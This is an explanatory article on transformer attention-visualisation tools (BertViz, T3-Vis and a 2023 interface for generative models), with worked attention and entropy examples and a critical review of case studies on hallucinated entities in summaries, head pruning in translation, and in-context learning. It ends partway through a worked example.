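# Case Studies of Transformer Visualisation in NLP Research: What Was Found and What It Shows About Usefulness

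## What transformer visualisation tools show and how researchers use them

A transformer visualisation tool is an interactive program that displays the numbers a transformer computes while it processes text. The transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A single paragraph of input can produce millions of intermediate numbers, and in the late 2010s researchers in natural language processing (NLP) began to write software that turns some of them into coloured grids, lines and maps. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) demonstrated an early example, BertViz, on BERT and GPT-2, two prominent models of the day. *T3-Vis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) added maps of whole datasets and importance scores for the parts of a model. *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023)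 extended the approach to models that write text. Such papers usually support their tools with case studies, in which a researcher applies the tool to a real problem and reports the findings.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which updates every vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers, and each hidden state has 768 numbers.

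In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. Only the attention step moves information between tokens, which is much of the reason it appeals to people who want to see how a model processes text.

The attention step consists of several attention heads running in parallel. A head multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices, which gives every token three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with all the keys, turns the results into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, write this for all tokens at once:

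$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the number of components in each key. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights for one token are positive and sum to 1. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and dividing it by $\sqrt{d_k}$ brings the variance back to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that, without this scaling, large scores would push the softmax into a region where gradients nearly vanish.

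In an example with made-up numbers, the input is "the cat slept", the head has $d_k=4$, and the query for the token "slept" is (1, 2, 0, 1).

| Token | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by √4 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 1, 2) | 2 | 1 | 0.09 |
| cat | (2, 2, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 0.67 |
| slept | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.24 |

If the values are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), the head's output for "slept" is 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 2) + 0.24 × (1, 1), or about (0.33, 1.58).

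When the user clicks on "slept", the tool colours each token by its weight, so "the" (0.09) stays almost white, "cat" (0.67) turns dark and "slept" (0.24) takes a middling shade. BertViz instead draws lines between tokens, with heavier lines for larger weights. Its "neuron view" also shows how the weights are calculated, from the query and keys through their component-by-component products and dot products to the final weights. These views don't show the values. A token with a large weight and a value close to zero adds almost nothing to the output, which is one reason researchers dispute what attention weights explain.

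Every head has its own matrices and so produces its own pattern. BERT-Large has 24 layers of 16 heads, and Vig points out that this makes 384 different patterns for each input. An input of 128 tokens produces more than six million attention weights.

### Encoders, decoders and cross-attention

Vaswani and colleagues built their model for translation. Its encoder processes the source sentence, and its decoder then generates the translation one token at a time, taking each new token as input for the next. Summarisation systems often have the same encoder-decoder design. BERT uses only the encoder and suits tasks such as classification. GPT-2 uses only the decoder and continues the text that the user enters as a prompt. Most later large language models are also decoder-only.

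Whether a model is an encoder or a decoder determines which tokens can receive weight in a row. In an encoder, a token can draw on the whole input. In a decoder, the model sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so that no token can draw on text that does not exist yet. Suppose the scaled scores for "cat" in the example are 1 for "the", 2 for "cat" and 3 for "slept". In an encoder, the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. In a decoder, "slept" is masked and the other two weights are 0.27 and 0.73. Part of the difference between pictures from BERT and GPT-2 therefore comes from the mask rather than from what the models learned.

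The attention described so far is self-attention, in which queries, keys and values come from the same text. An encoder-decoder model also has cross-attention, in which the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder's output. Each row of cross-attention weights therefore links one token of the translation or summary to all the source tokens, which makes it the natural display for seeing where in the source a word came from. The 2023 interface by Li and colleagues splits each cell of its decoder grid in two, with the cross-attention head on top in blue and the self-attention head below in red.

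### Maps of hidden states

Attention weights describe one text at a time. To show a whole dataset, the tools use a projection, a two-dimensional map on which each point is one example. The 2023 interface averages the hidden states of an example's tokens into one vector, then reduces that vector from hundreds of dimensions to two. It takes the hidden states from the encoder if the model has one, and otherwise from the decoder.

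Researchers mostly use two algorithms for this, t-SNE and UMAP. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) describes t-SNE, which is designed to give each data point a place on a two- or three-dimensional map. *UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) describes an algorithm that measures the distances around each point on a scale set by that point's nearest neighbours and converts them into connection strengths. It then moves the points around on a plane until the connections there match the original ones as closely as possible.

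Older methods such as principal component analysis are designed to preserve distances throughout the data, whereas t-SNE favours distances between close neighbours. McInnes and colleagues say that UMAP "arguably" keeps more of the global structure than t-SNE, and the 2023 tool paper repeats the claim without "arguably". Both methods inevitably lose some information, a concern raised by NLP researchers who saw a demonstration of T3-Vis.

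T3-Vis also offers a scatterplot that doesn't use projection. One axis shows the model's confidence on an example, and the other shows how much that confidence varied between epochs, the successive passes through the training data. Examples with low confidence and low variability are those the model got wrong throughout training.

### Which heads matter

A grid of 144 heads is too much to inspect one by one, so the tools rank them. The obvious measure of a head's importance is how much worse the model does without it. Finding that out exactly means running the model again for every head, and the usual shortcut comes from work on shrinking image-recognition networks. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, define the importance of a parameter $w_m$ as the squared change in the error $E$ when they set it to zero. They then approximate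 that change with a straight line:

$$\mathcal{I}_m=\big(E(\mathbf{W})-E(\mathbf{W}\,|\,w_m=0)\big)^2\approx(g_m w_m)^2$$

Here $g_m$ is the gradient, the slope of the error with respect to $w_m$. A parameter of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 has a predicted effect of 0.1 and a score of 0.01. This is a first-order Taylor estimate. It takes little computation because one backward pass, as used in training, gives the slopes for all parameters.

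Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, apply the idea to whole heads. They multiply the output of head $h$ by a switch $\xi_h$, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and ask how steeply the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the model's error on an example) changes with the switch:

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\xi_h}\right|=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\text{Att}_h(x)^{T}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\text{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

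$\text{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output on input $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over inputs. The absolute value stops examples where the head helps from cancelling examples where it hurts.

T3-Vis adapts the estimate of Molchanov and colleagues and sums over all the parameters of a head. One can compute this sum by adding the products $g_m w_m$ and squaring the total, or by squaring each product before adding. Molchanov and colleagues found that squaring the total tracks the true effect very poorly for large groups of parameters, because the average gradient approaches zero once training has converged. A head in standard BERT has nearly 200,000 parameters, and Li and colleagues do not specify which sum T3-Vis computes.

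The 2023 interface uses a different score, attention attribution, which Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, developed on BERT. Rather than taking the slope at a single point, they scale all the attention weights in a layer up from zero to their actual values and accumulate the slopes on the way:

$$\text{Attr}_h(A)=A_h\odot\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\,d\alpha$$

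$A$ contains the layer's attention weights, $A_h$ contains those of head $h$, $F$ is the model's output, and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. In practice, an average over 20 steps replaces the integral. The result is a score for every pair of tokens, which is high when the connection has a large attention weight and affects the prediction. A head's importance is its highest score in each example, averaged over examples: $I_h=\mathbb{E}_x[\max(\text{Attr}_h(A))]$.

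Hao and colleagues tested these rankings by removing BERT's heads in order of importance, lowest first, with each score computed from 200 examples. They used MNLI, a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. With only a tenth of the heads left, accuracy was about 60% when attention attribution ranked the heads and about 40% when the Taylor estimate did; guessing among the three labels would give roughly a third. The two methods generally performed similarly, so a tool builder could justify using either.

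A head with a pale cell may still be doing something, though. Michel and colleagues switched off the encoder self-attention heads of a translation model one at a time. Removing a head made a statistically significant difference to translation quality in only 8 of 96 cases, and in half of those the translations got better. They concluded that most heads are redundant *given the rest*. Two heads that do the same job can each look dispensable as long as the other is there.

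The choice of formula also affects which heads appear important. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) combines the gradient score with a measure of how concentrated or spread out a head's attention is. Pruning by the gradient score alone removed heads mostly from the lower layers, while pruning by the combined score removed heads from across the whole network. A researcher who opens only the dark cells would therefore look at different heads depending on which score the tool uses.

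### Which words matter

Input attribution scores each input token by how much it pushed the model towards or away from an output. The simplest version, which T3-Vis calls the input gradient, multiplies the token's vector by the slope of the output with respect to that vector. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how this can fail, using a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so $x$ gets a score of zero, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

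Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline $x'$ and averages the slope along the straight line to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the entire change in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a vector of zeros as the baseline. The 2023 interface computes attributions separately for every token the model generates, so a user can click on a name in a summary and see which source words raised or lowered its score.

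Some questions are about pairs of words. Did the model connect this word in the question with that word in the answer? Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extended integrated gradients to pairs with a method that relies on second derivatives. For larger models Li and colleagues found the memory requirements prohibitive. They add up the attention attribution scores of all heads instead:

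$$\text{Attr}(A^{l})=\sum_{h}\text{Attr}_h(A^{l})=[a^{l}_{i,j}]$$

The entry $a^{l}_{i,j}$ is a reasonable proxy for the interaction between tokens $i$ and $j$ in layer $l$, but it counts only direct links. If two words influence the prediction through a third token that combines information from both, the pair's entry does not include that influence.

### A session with a tool

The T3-Vis paper describes how researchers investigated why a BERT-based model misclassified texts from Yahoo Answers, a dataset with ten topics. They first filtered the map by true and predicted label to show only the errors they cared about. Misclassified points far from any cluster of correct ones had often been mislabelled by human annotators, so the researchers concentrated on errors inside the clusters and on examples the model had got wrong throughout training.

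They then opened these examples one at a time and coloured the words by input gradient. The model had classified one text about business and finance as sport because of the words "hockey player", "football player" and "baseball player", which came from a list of job titles in a discussion of work in Michigan. In another text, from the entertainment category, the names of two actors indicated the topic, but the model's prediction depended on other words.

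To study how a model handles text in general, users go through its attention heads. They pick a dark cell in the importance grid, click on a token, and see that token's row of weights as shading across the text. They then try other tokens and documents to see whether the pattern recurs. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2021) describe one such search in *Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation*. They looked at the three most important heads in each layer, using five randomly chosen examples per task and fewer than half of the tokens in each example. The search took under an hour per task.

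A printed figure could reproduce any one of these screens, but its author has to choose the head, token and sentence beforehand, out of the millions of weights in a model like BERT-Large, and the reader cannot ask for a different one. With a tool, someone who suspects that a head links repeated words can test the idea on ten more sentences in a few minutes, and drop it if it fails. Because the views are linked, filtering the map also narrows the list of texts, so a user can easily find the worst summaries and read one of them. T3-Vis can also show two training checkpoints side by side, and it lets the user delete a head and see the effect on the prediction for the selected example.

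Researchers disagree about how useful it is to inspect models with these tools. The tools' builders hold that inspection advances research because it leads people to explanations and improvements they would otherwise have missed. Others think that inspection only suggests a pattern, and that researchers have to measure a whole dataset to find out whether it is there. Sceptics reply that a case study shows little without stronger tests, such as changing the model's computation or comparing people who have the tool with people who do not. The dispute is about whether the display shows what the model uses, whether the pattern holds beyond the examples viewed, and whether researchers would have reached the same finding without the tool.

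## Three studies of text-generating models: invented names, translation and question answering

Tool builders usually have in mind open research problems for which nobody has a good hypothesis yet. For example, a summarisation model may write a false name while the standard quality scores hardly change, and a researcher who wants to fix it does not know where to start. Li and colleagues, who built the 2023 interface, argue that researchers get little insight from neural networks into how to improve them. They want to find out how much each component contributes to the output and whether the model concentrates on particular parts of the input. Ecco, an earlier library with similar displays, runs in a programming notebook and handles one example at a time. With the 2023 interface, a researcher can explore a whole dataset, even without deep knowledge of the model.

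As evidence that this is useful, Li and colleagues present three case studies, on summarisation, translation and question answering. Each describes an unidentified "user", who may have been one of the authors. Li and colleagues do not say how many examples were inspected, and they report no effect sizes or statistical tests.

### Invented names in summaries

The first study concerns PEGASUS, an encoder-decoder model that writes summaries, and XSum, a collection of BBC articles, each with a journalist's one-sentence summary. Summarisation models often write things the article does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. Earlier studies had found that over 30% of the named entities (people, places, dates and numbers) in PEGASUS's summaries were hallucinations.

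The user first filtered the map of the dataset by a score for factual inconsistency between the entities in a summary and its source article. This left the articles whose summaries contained the most invented entities. The user opened some of them and noticed that the model often wrote a person's full name where the article gave only a first or last name.

Li and colleagues then compared the input attributions of invented and truthful entities. The words that contributed most to the invented ones tended to be stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). Invented entities also had more negative attributions, meaning that more input words counted against the name the model wrote. Their attributions had higher entropy, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that the model was less focused. They suggest that a summarisation system could filter out tokens whose entropy exceeds some threshold,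 since these may be false, but they did not test such a filter.

Entropy measures how evenly a total is spread. For shares $p_1,\dots,p_n$ that sum to 1, it is

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

With four source tokens, the entropy is 0 bits if one token has all of the attribution and 2 bits if each has a quarter. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.36 bits.

Attributions can be negative, but this formula cannot take negative numbers. A researcher first has to convert the scores into shares, and Li and colleagues do not explain how they did this. The choice of method can reverse the finding. In the made-up example below, the article contains the words "Mr Juncker told Parliament". The summary contains the name "Juncker", which is in the article, and "Jean-Claude", which is not.

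| Name in the summary | Mr | Juncker | told | Parliament | Entropy, ignoring minus signs | Entropy, negative scores set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juncker | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Jean-Claude | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 1.78 | 0.59 |

If the researcher ignores the minus signs, the invented name has the higher entropy, as in the case study, but setting negative scores to zero gives it by far the lower entropy. The invented entities in the case study did have more negative attributions, so this problem applies there. The maximum entropy also rises with article length, from about 8.2 bits for 300 tokens to 9.2 bits for 600, so a fixed threshold would tend to remove more words from summaries of long articles.

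Attention weights raise a milder version of the same problem. They are never negative, but a decoder-only model's weights on the source passage sum to less than 1 because some of the weight goes to other tokens. *AggTruth* (2025) adds the missing amount as one extra entry before computing the entropy, so weights of 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

Li and colleagues say their findings are consistent with earlier evidence that models generate hallucinated entities with low probability. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) reports that evidence, which comes from 800 XSum summaries generated by another model, BART. A team of five labelled all 2,838 entities in the summaries, searching online to check those that the article did not support. The article supported 1,921 of the entities. Another 441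 were unsupported but true, 421 were unsupported and either false or impossible to verify, and 55 misused information from the article.

About half of the invented entities were therefore correct. In one of these summaries, "Mr Juncker" had become "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is true and helps the reader. The user of the 2023 interface also kept finding expanded names like this in PEGASUS's summaries, and a filter that removed them could easily make the summaries worse. According to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), researchers disagree on whether a summary may add true facts from outside the document, such as the year of a London mayoral election.

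The link with low probability is also narrower than the case study suggests. Cao and colleagues computed a prior and a posterior probability for each entity. The prior came from a language model that was given only the rest of the summary, and the posterior came from a model that was also given the article. Both were low for false entities, but true entities mostly had high posteriors even when the article didn't support them. A low probability therefore suggests that a name is false, but it is a poor sign that the model invented it. Both probabilities also differ from the entropy of an attribution.

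Cao and colleagues then built a classifier that combines the two probabilities with a check of whether the entity appears in the article. The classifier correctly judged whether an entity was factual in 91% of cases, compared with 81% for the check alone. The check alone correctly judged whether an entity was hallucinated in 93% of cases, and the full classifier did no better. An entropy filter would have to beat this check, which doesn't require access to the model.

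They also used their classifier to improve a summariser, by penalising it during training for entities that the classifier labelled false. The share of factual entities, measured with the same classifier, rose from 82.8% to 92.5%. A separate automatic measure of faithfulness also rose, from 34.6 to 40.8. ROUGE-1, a score for word overlap with the journalist's summary, fell by about two points.

Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, tested the entropy idea on a different task. They asked six language models tens of thousands of factual questions, without giving them a source document, and computed integrated gradients for the first token of each answer. For each question token, they took the length of its attribution vector. Lengths cannot be negative, so the sign problem did not arise.

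They illustrate the idea with two answers from Falcon-40B. Asked which Mediterranean island the resort town of Sliema is on, the model correctly answered Malta, and the attributions were concentrated on "town" and "island". Asked which Scottish hero became guardian of Scotland in 1297, it answered Robert the Bruce instead of William Wallace, and the attributions were spread over the whole question. Over the full datasets, the pattern in this convincing pair mostly disappeared. Wrong answers had *lower* entropy on average for questions about capitals, founders and birthplaces, and slightly higher entropy for general trivia. All the differences were small.

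Snyder and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect wrong answers and measured them by AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers trained on the attributions scored between 0.34 and 0.68 and were close to chance in more than half the cases. Those trained on self-attention scores reached 0.61 to 0.81, and those trained on feed-forward activations did about as well.

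This doesn't settle what happens in PEGASUS, which has an article to draw on, but it is a reason for caution because Li and colleagues also illustrate their finding with a single pair, one truthful entity and one invented. Others have continued to use the signal. *DioR* (2025) describes a retrieval system that judges, before Llama 2 7B starts to write, whether the model can answer a question. The paper presents the distribution of attribution entropy in that model as part of its evidence.

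### Later detectors that use attention weights

The broader idea behind the case study, that a model's internals contain signs of hallucination, has held up better than the entropy filter. The closest test is by Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, who worked on summaries and on questions with a source passage. For each attention head, they compared the average weight on a token of the source with the average weight on a token that the model had already written:

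$$\text{LR}=\frac{A(\text{context})}{A(\text{context})+A(\text{new})}$$

If an attention head puts 0.8 of its weight on a source of 400 tokens and 0.2 on the 20 tokens written so far, the average weight per token is 0.002 for the source and 0.01 for the written tokens. The ratio is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.01), or about 0.17, even though most of the weight is on the source.

Chuang and colleagues computed this ratio for all 1,024 heads of Llama 2 7B Chat and trained a linear classifier on the results. The labels came from GPT-4o and matched human judgements on 97% of a sample of 70 summaries. After training on question answering, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.85 on summaries when passage boundaries were known in advance, compared with 0.84 for the best classifier trained on hidden states. On text cut into eight-token windows, which is closer to what a working filter would handle, the scores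 fell to 0.66 and 0.58 respectively.

Even this weaker signal helped reduce hallucinations. Chuang and colleagues had the model write eight candidate continuations at a time and kept the one with the best score. On 1,000 XSum articles, the number of summaries with hallucinations fell from 510 to 414. An off-the-shelf model that checks whether one text follows from another worked equally well for choosing continuations, but its training used roughly 700 times as many examples.

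The classifier relied on many heads, which is a problem for anyone who inspects them one at a time. With only the ten heads that had the largest coefficients, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and it took about 100 heads to recover most of the performance. In some heads, more weight on the source was associated with truthful text, and in others with hallucination, so a user clicking through the cells of an importance grid could have found a head to support either conclusion.

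Other signals seem to be concentrated in fewer heads. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) identifies a small group of heads whose weight on the preceding token drops when the model makes a mistake. In one example, the model wrote "falcon" where the answer should have been gloves and a dagger, and the weight in one head fell sharply at that word. A person could notice this drop on a display. The two results are compatible because this weight is a different quantity from the lookback ratio.

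Where attributions go may matter more than how widely they spread. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) found that hallucinated fragments had more of their attribution going to the model's own earlier text, while faithful fragments depended more on the material the user had supplied. The 2023 interface shows attributions for earlier output tokens as well as for the article, so its user could have looked for this pattern.

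Results for attention also vary a good deal between models and datasets. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.94 for attention entropy in the first block of three models, on a dataset with evidence passages. On three other datasets, its best AUROCs for attention entropy in any block examined ranged from 0.49 to 0.77. In *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), a study of clinical summaries, a score computed from attention weights reached 0.767 for a medical model. For Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, only the version of the score based on the largest weight was clearly better than chance. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports that attention features beat measures of the model's uncertainty on speech similar to the training data, and worked best with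 stronger models and cleaner recordings.

The entropy of the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible next tokens can also flag doubtful answers, and it takes less computation than attributions. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) examined 2,000 answers based on retrieved documents and found a correlation of 0.85 between this entropy and the hallucination rate. Of the low-entropy answers, 94% were factually grounded, while 72% of the high-entropy answers contained hallucinations. Someone who only wants to flag doubtful answers may therefore not need to look inside the model. Attributions could still help to explain an error, but Li and colleagues proposed using them as a filter.

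### A few important heads in a translation model

In the second case study, the user examined OPUS-MT, an English-to-Chinese translation model. Its encoder and decoder each have six layers with eight heads per layer, which gives 48 heads each for encoder self-attention, decoder self-attention and cross-attention. The user filtered the documents by length, opened the importance grids, and saw that only a few heads stood out in both the encoder and the decoder.

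The important encoder heads either put their weight on the previous token, the next token or other tokens in the same sentence, or matched tokens to words of similar meaning elsewhere in the text. The cross-attention heads aligned the two languages, some by linking a Chinese token to the English token with the same meaning and others by linking it to the whole corresponding English sentence. Li and colleagues concluded that developers might prune most of the heads, or force heads to follow these patterns directly, which some of the same researchers had already done with summarisation models.

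They were inspired by an earlier study that had measured such roles. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) trained models of the same size to translate English into Russian, German and French. They ranked the heads by layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the score of the predicted token back through the network and divides it among the components that produced it. They too began by looking at attention matrices, then set criteria and checked the heads on a large number of sentences.

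A head counted as positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position, in practice the previous or next token, at least 90% of the time. A head counted as syntactic if it linked words in a given grammatical relation clearly more often than a rule that always picks the most common position for that relation. In the English–Russian model trained on the WMT translation data, the best head for linking verbs to their objects was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the position rule. For linking nouns to their adjectives, the figures were 74% and 72%.

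The second comparison is a good argument for a baseline. On a display, a head that connects "red" with "car" looks as if it has learned grammar, but a head that always picks the neighbouring word would look nearly the same. The user of the 2023 interface didn't report any syntactic heads. OPUS-MT may not have any, or they may be hard to recognise without a parser to mark the grammatical relations. The case study also has no criterion for "local" or "matching", so nobody can count how many of the important heads fit the description.

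Voita and colleagues also found that, in every model, one head in the first layer pointed to rare words. In the models trained on film subtitles, it pointed to the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon word. This head was the most important in its layer, although its weights were fairly spread out. A user who looked only for dark, concentrated patterns could easily miss it.

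To find out how many heads a model needs, Voita and colleagues attached a gate to each encoder head and continued training with a penalty for every open gate. They kept the decoder fixed so that it could not compensate for the missing heads. On the WMT data, a model with 10 of the 48 encoder heads scored within 0.15 points of the full model on BLEU, which measures similarity to reference translations. On the simpler subtitles, a model with four heads scored within 0.25 points. A model with 17 heads still had all the roles they had identified. With fewer, some roles moved to other heads, and positional heads began to follow grammatical relations as well.

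When they put gates on all three types of attention, the encoder's self-attention heads were pruned first, and cross-attention was the most important type on both datasets. A developer applying the case study's advice would therefore gain much more from pruning the encoder than from pruning the alignment heads. Models trained from scratch with the reduced number of heads generally did worse than pruned ones, so the extra heads are apparently useful during training even if the finished model doesn't need them.

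The finding that few heads matter has been repeated often enough to be fairly safe. Michel and colleagues could reduce some layers to a single head. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reaches a similar result in a simplified mathematical model, where a layer with $H$ heads and $F$ hidden features to detect can lose about $H-F$ heads without much harm, or about six heads if it has eight heads and two features. For OPUS-MT itself, the evidence is still a grid with few dark cells. Li and colleagues did not test how removing heads affected the translations, so the case study mostly shows that a person using the interface can rediscover part of a known result in another model.

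### A wrong answer to a common-sense question

The third study is about in-context learning, in which a language model performs a task after a few worked examples in its prompt. The model was MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large fine-tuned on many tasks to improve its learning from such examples. The test was CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. For each possible answer, the model computes the perplexity of the question and answer together, which measures how improbable the text is under the model. It then selects the answer with the lowest perplexity.

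The user saw in the importance grid that a few heads in the lower layers stood out, and that three of the five most important were in the first layer. The user then filtered the map for wrong answers that had low perplexity under the model, and selected those with the highest relative loss. The worked examples in the prompt were the same every time, so the user looked only at the interaction scores between words in the question and words in the answer.

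One question was what people who tend to postpone work will have to do to finish on time. The correct answer was "hasten", but the model chose "antedate". The token "postpone" had a high interaction score with "antedate" and a low one with "hasten". Li and colleagues interpreted this as the same matching of related words as in the translation model. They hypothesise that the worked examples help the model locate a concept it has already learned, but that the answer still depends on correlations in the data used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

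That idea is plausible, but the example gives it little support. "Hasten" and "antedate" both suggest doing something earlier, so they are about equally related to "postpone". If the model simply matched related words, they should have similar scores. The user also looked only at the model's worst errors. Correct answers may show equally strong links between question and answer, and if so, the links would not explain the errors. A low interaction score for "hasten" also does not rule out an indirect influence.

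The two halves of the hypothesis would need separate tests, and Li and colleagues ran neither. Testing what the worked examples contribute would mean changing or removing them, but they were the same throughout. Tracing the association to pretraining would mean comparing the scores with how often the words occur together in the pretraining data, and also ruling out the later fine-tuning, which could have produced the same association. Li and colleagues also did not look for induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token and which other researchers have linked to in-context learning. A simpler check would have been to replace "postpone" with an unrelated verb in a few dozen questions and see whether the model still preferred the wrong answers.

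## Attention patterns found by eye and built into new models

The builders of the 2023 interface did not test the suggestions that came out of its case studies. Some of the same researchers had already gone further with T3-Vis, their earlier tool. They noticed patterns in the attention weights of a summarisation model, measured how common the patterns were, forced other models to follow them, and reported how much the summaries improved. This is the tool builders' best evidence that visualisation is useful, because they changed a model based on what they saw on a display and the change had a measurable effect.

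### How T3-Vis came about

Li and colleagues began by asking five NLP researchers what they would like to see in a visualisation tool that sped up work with pretrained transformers. They drew up five requirements from the answers and the published literature: the tool should show hidden states, attention patterns, the importance of heads, input attributions, and the role of each example in training. They turned these into nine questions that a user should be able to answer, such as whether a dataset contains mislabelled examples and how removing heads affects a model.

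They then demonstrated the tool to a focus group of 20 researchers who regularly worked with such models and who commented as they watched. Most of the praise was for how the tool displays attention, especially on long documents, where BertViz's lines between tokens work less well. Some participants thought the tool would be more useful for classification than for other tasks, because the examples form clearer clusters on the map. A few wanted to try it on their own data. This suggests that the tool appealed to its intended users, but they had only watched someone else use it.

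Members of the builders' own research group carried out both case studies. In the Yahoo Answers study, a developer could correct the labels of the mislabelled outliers straight away, though the researchers did not count these outliers. For the model's own errors, such as the one caused by "hockey player", they proposed adding encyclopaedic knowledge and information about discourse structure (how the parts of a text relate to each other), but the T3-Vis paper includes no test of either.

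The other study looked at BERTSum, a version of BERT that summarises a news article by selecting its most informative sentences. A marker token precedes each sentence in the input, and a small classifier scores the sentence from the marker's final hidden state. In one of the most important heads, the researchers saw the token "victim" put almost all of its attention weight on other occurrences of "victim". In other important heads, tokens put more weight on their own sentence or on the tokens next to them. The researchers saw the same behaviour in RoBERTaSum, which uses a different pretrained model.

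### From a glance to a measurement

In *Human Interpretation and Exploitation of Self-attention Patterns in Transformers*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2021) turned this exploration into a procedure. A later version of the study, *Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation*, added a second task, finding the points where a document changes subject. The visual search took less than an hour for each task.

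The search depends on the importance scores, so the researchers first checked which estimate to trust. They removed BERTSum's 144 heads one at a time and recorded how much the loss rose on the validation set (data held back from training). They then compared these results with three estimates that needed less computation, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. The Taylor estimate scored 0.83, layer-wise relevance propagation 0.64, and the switch method of Michel and colleagues 0.60. Few tool users make this check. In this case, it indicated that the dark cells on the display were a fairly good guide to which heads mattered for this model, at least when heads were removed one at a time.

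The researchers found three kinds of attention pattern. In the matching-token pattern, a token attends to occurrences of the same token. In the same-sentence pattern, it attends to tokens in its own sentence (for topic segmentation, in its own stretch of context). In the adjacent-token pattern, it attends to the token immediately before or after it.

To find out whether these held beyond the examples on the screen, Li and colleagues defined the *global relevance* of a pattern $P$ for a head $h$. A pattern is any condition that a program can check for a pair of tokens. For a single text $x$ with $|x|$ tokens, they add up the attention weights on all pairs that satisfy the condition and divide by the number of tokens. They then average over the dataset $X$:

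$$\text{gr}(x,P,h)=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=1}^{|x|}\sum_{j=1}^{|x|}\alpha^{h}_{i,j}\,\mathbb{1}_{P(x_i,x_j)}\qquad\quad \text{GR}(P,h)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\text{gr}(x,P,h)$$

Here $\alpha^{h}_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$ in head $h$, and $\mathbb{1}_{P(x_i,x_j)}$ is 1 if the pair fits the pattern and 0 otherwise. Since each token's weights sum to 1, the result lies between 0 and 1.

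Take the text "dogs like other dogs" and a head with the made-up weights below. Each row shows where one token's weight goes.

| | dogs (1st) | like | other | dogs (4th) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dogs (1st)** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **like** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **other** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **dogs (4th)** | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

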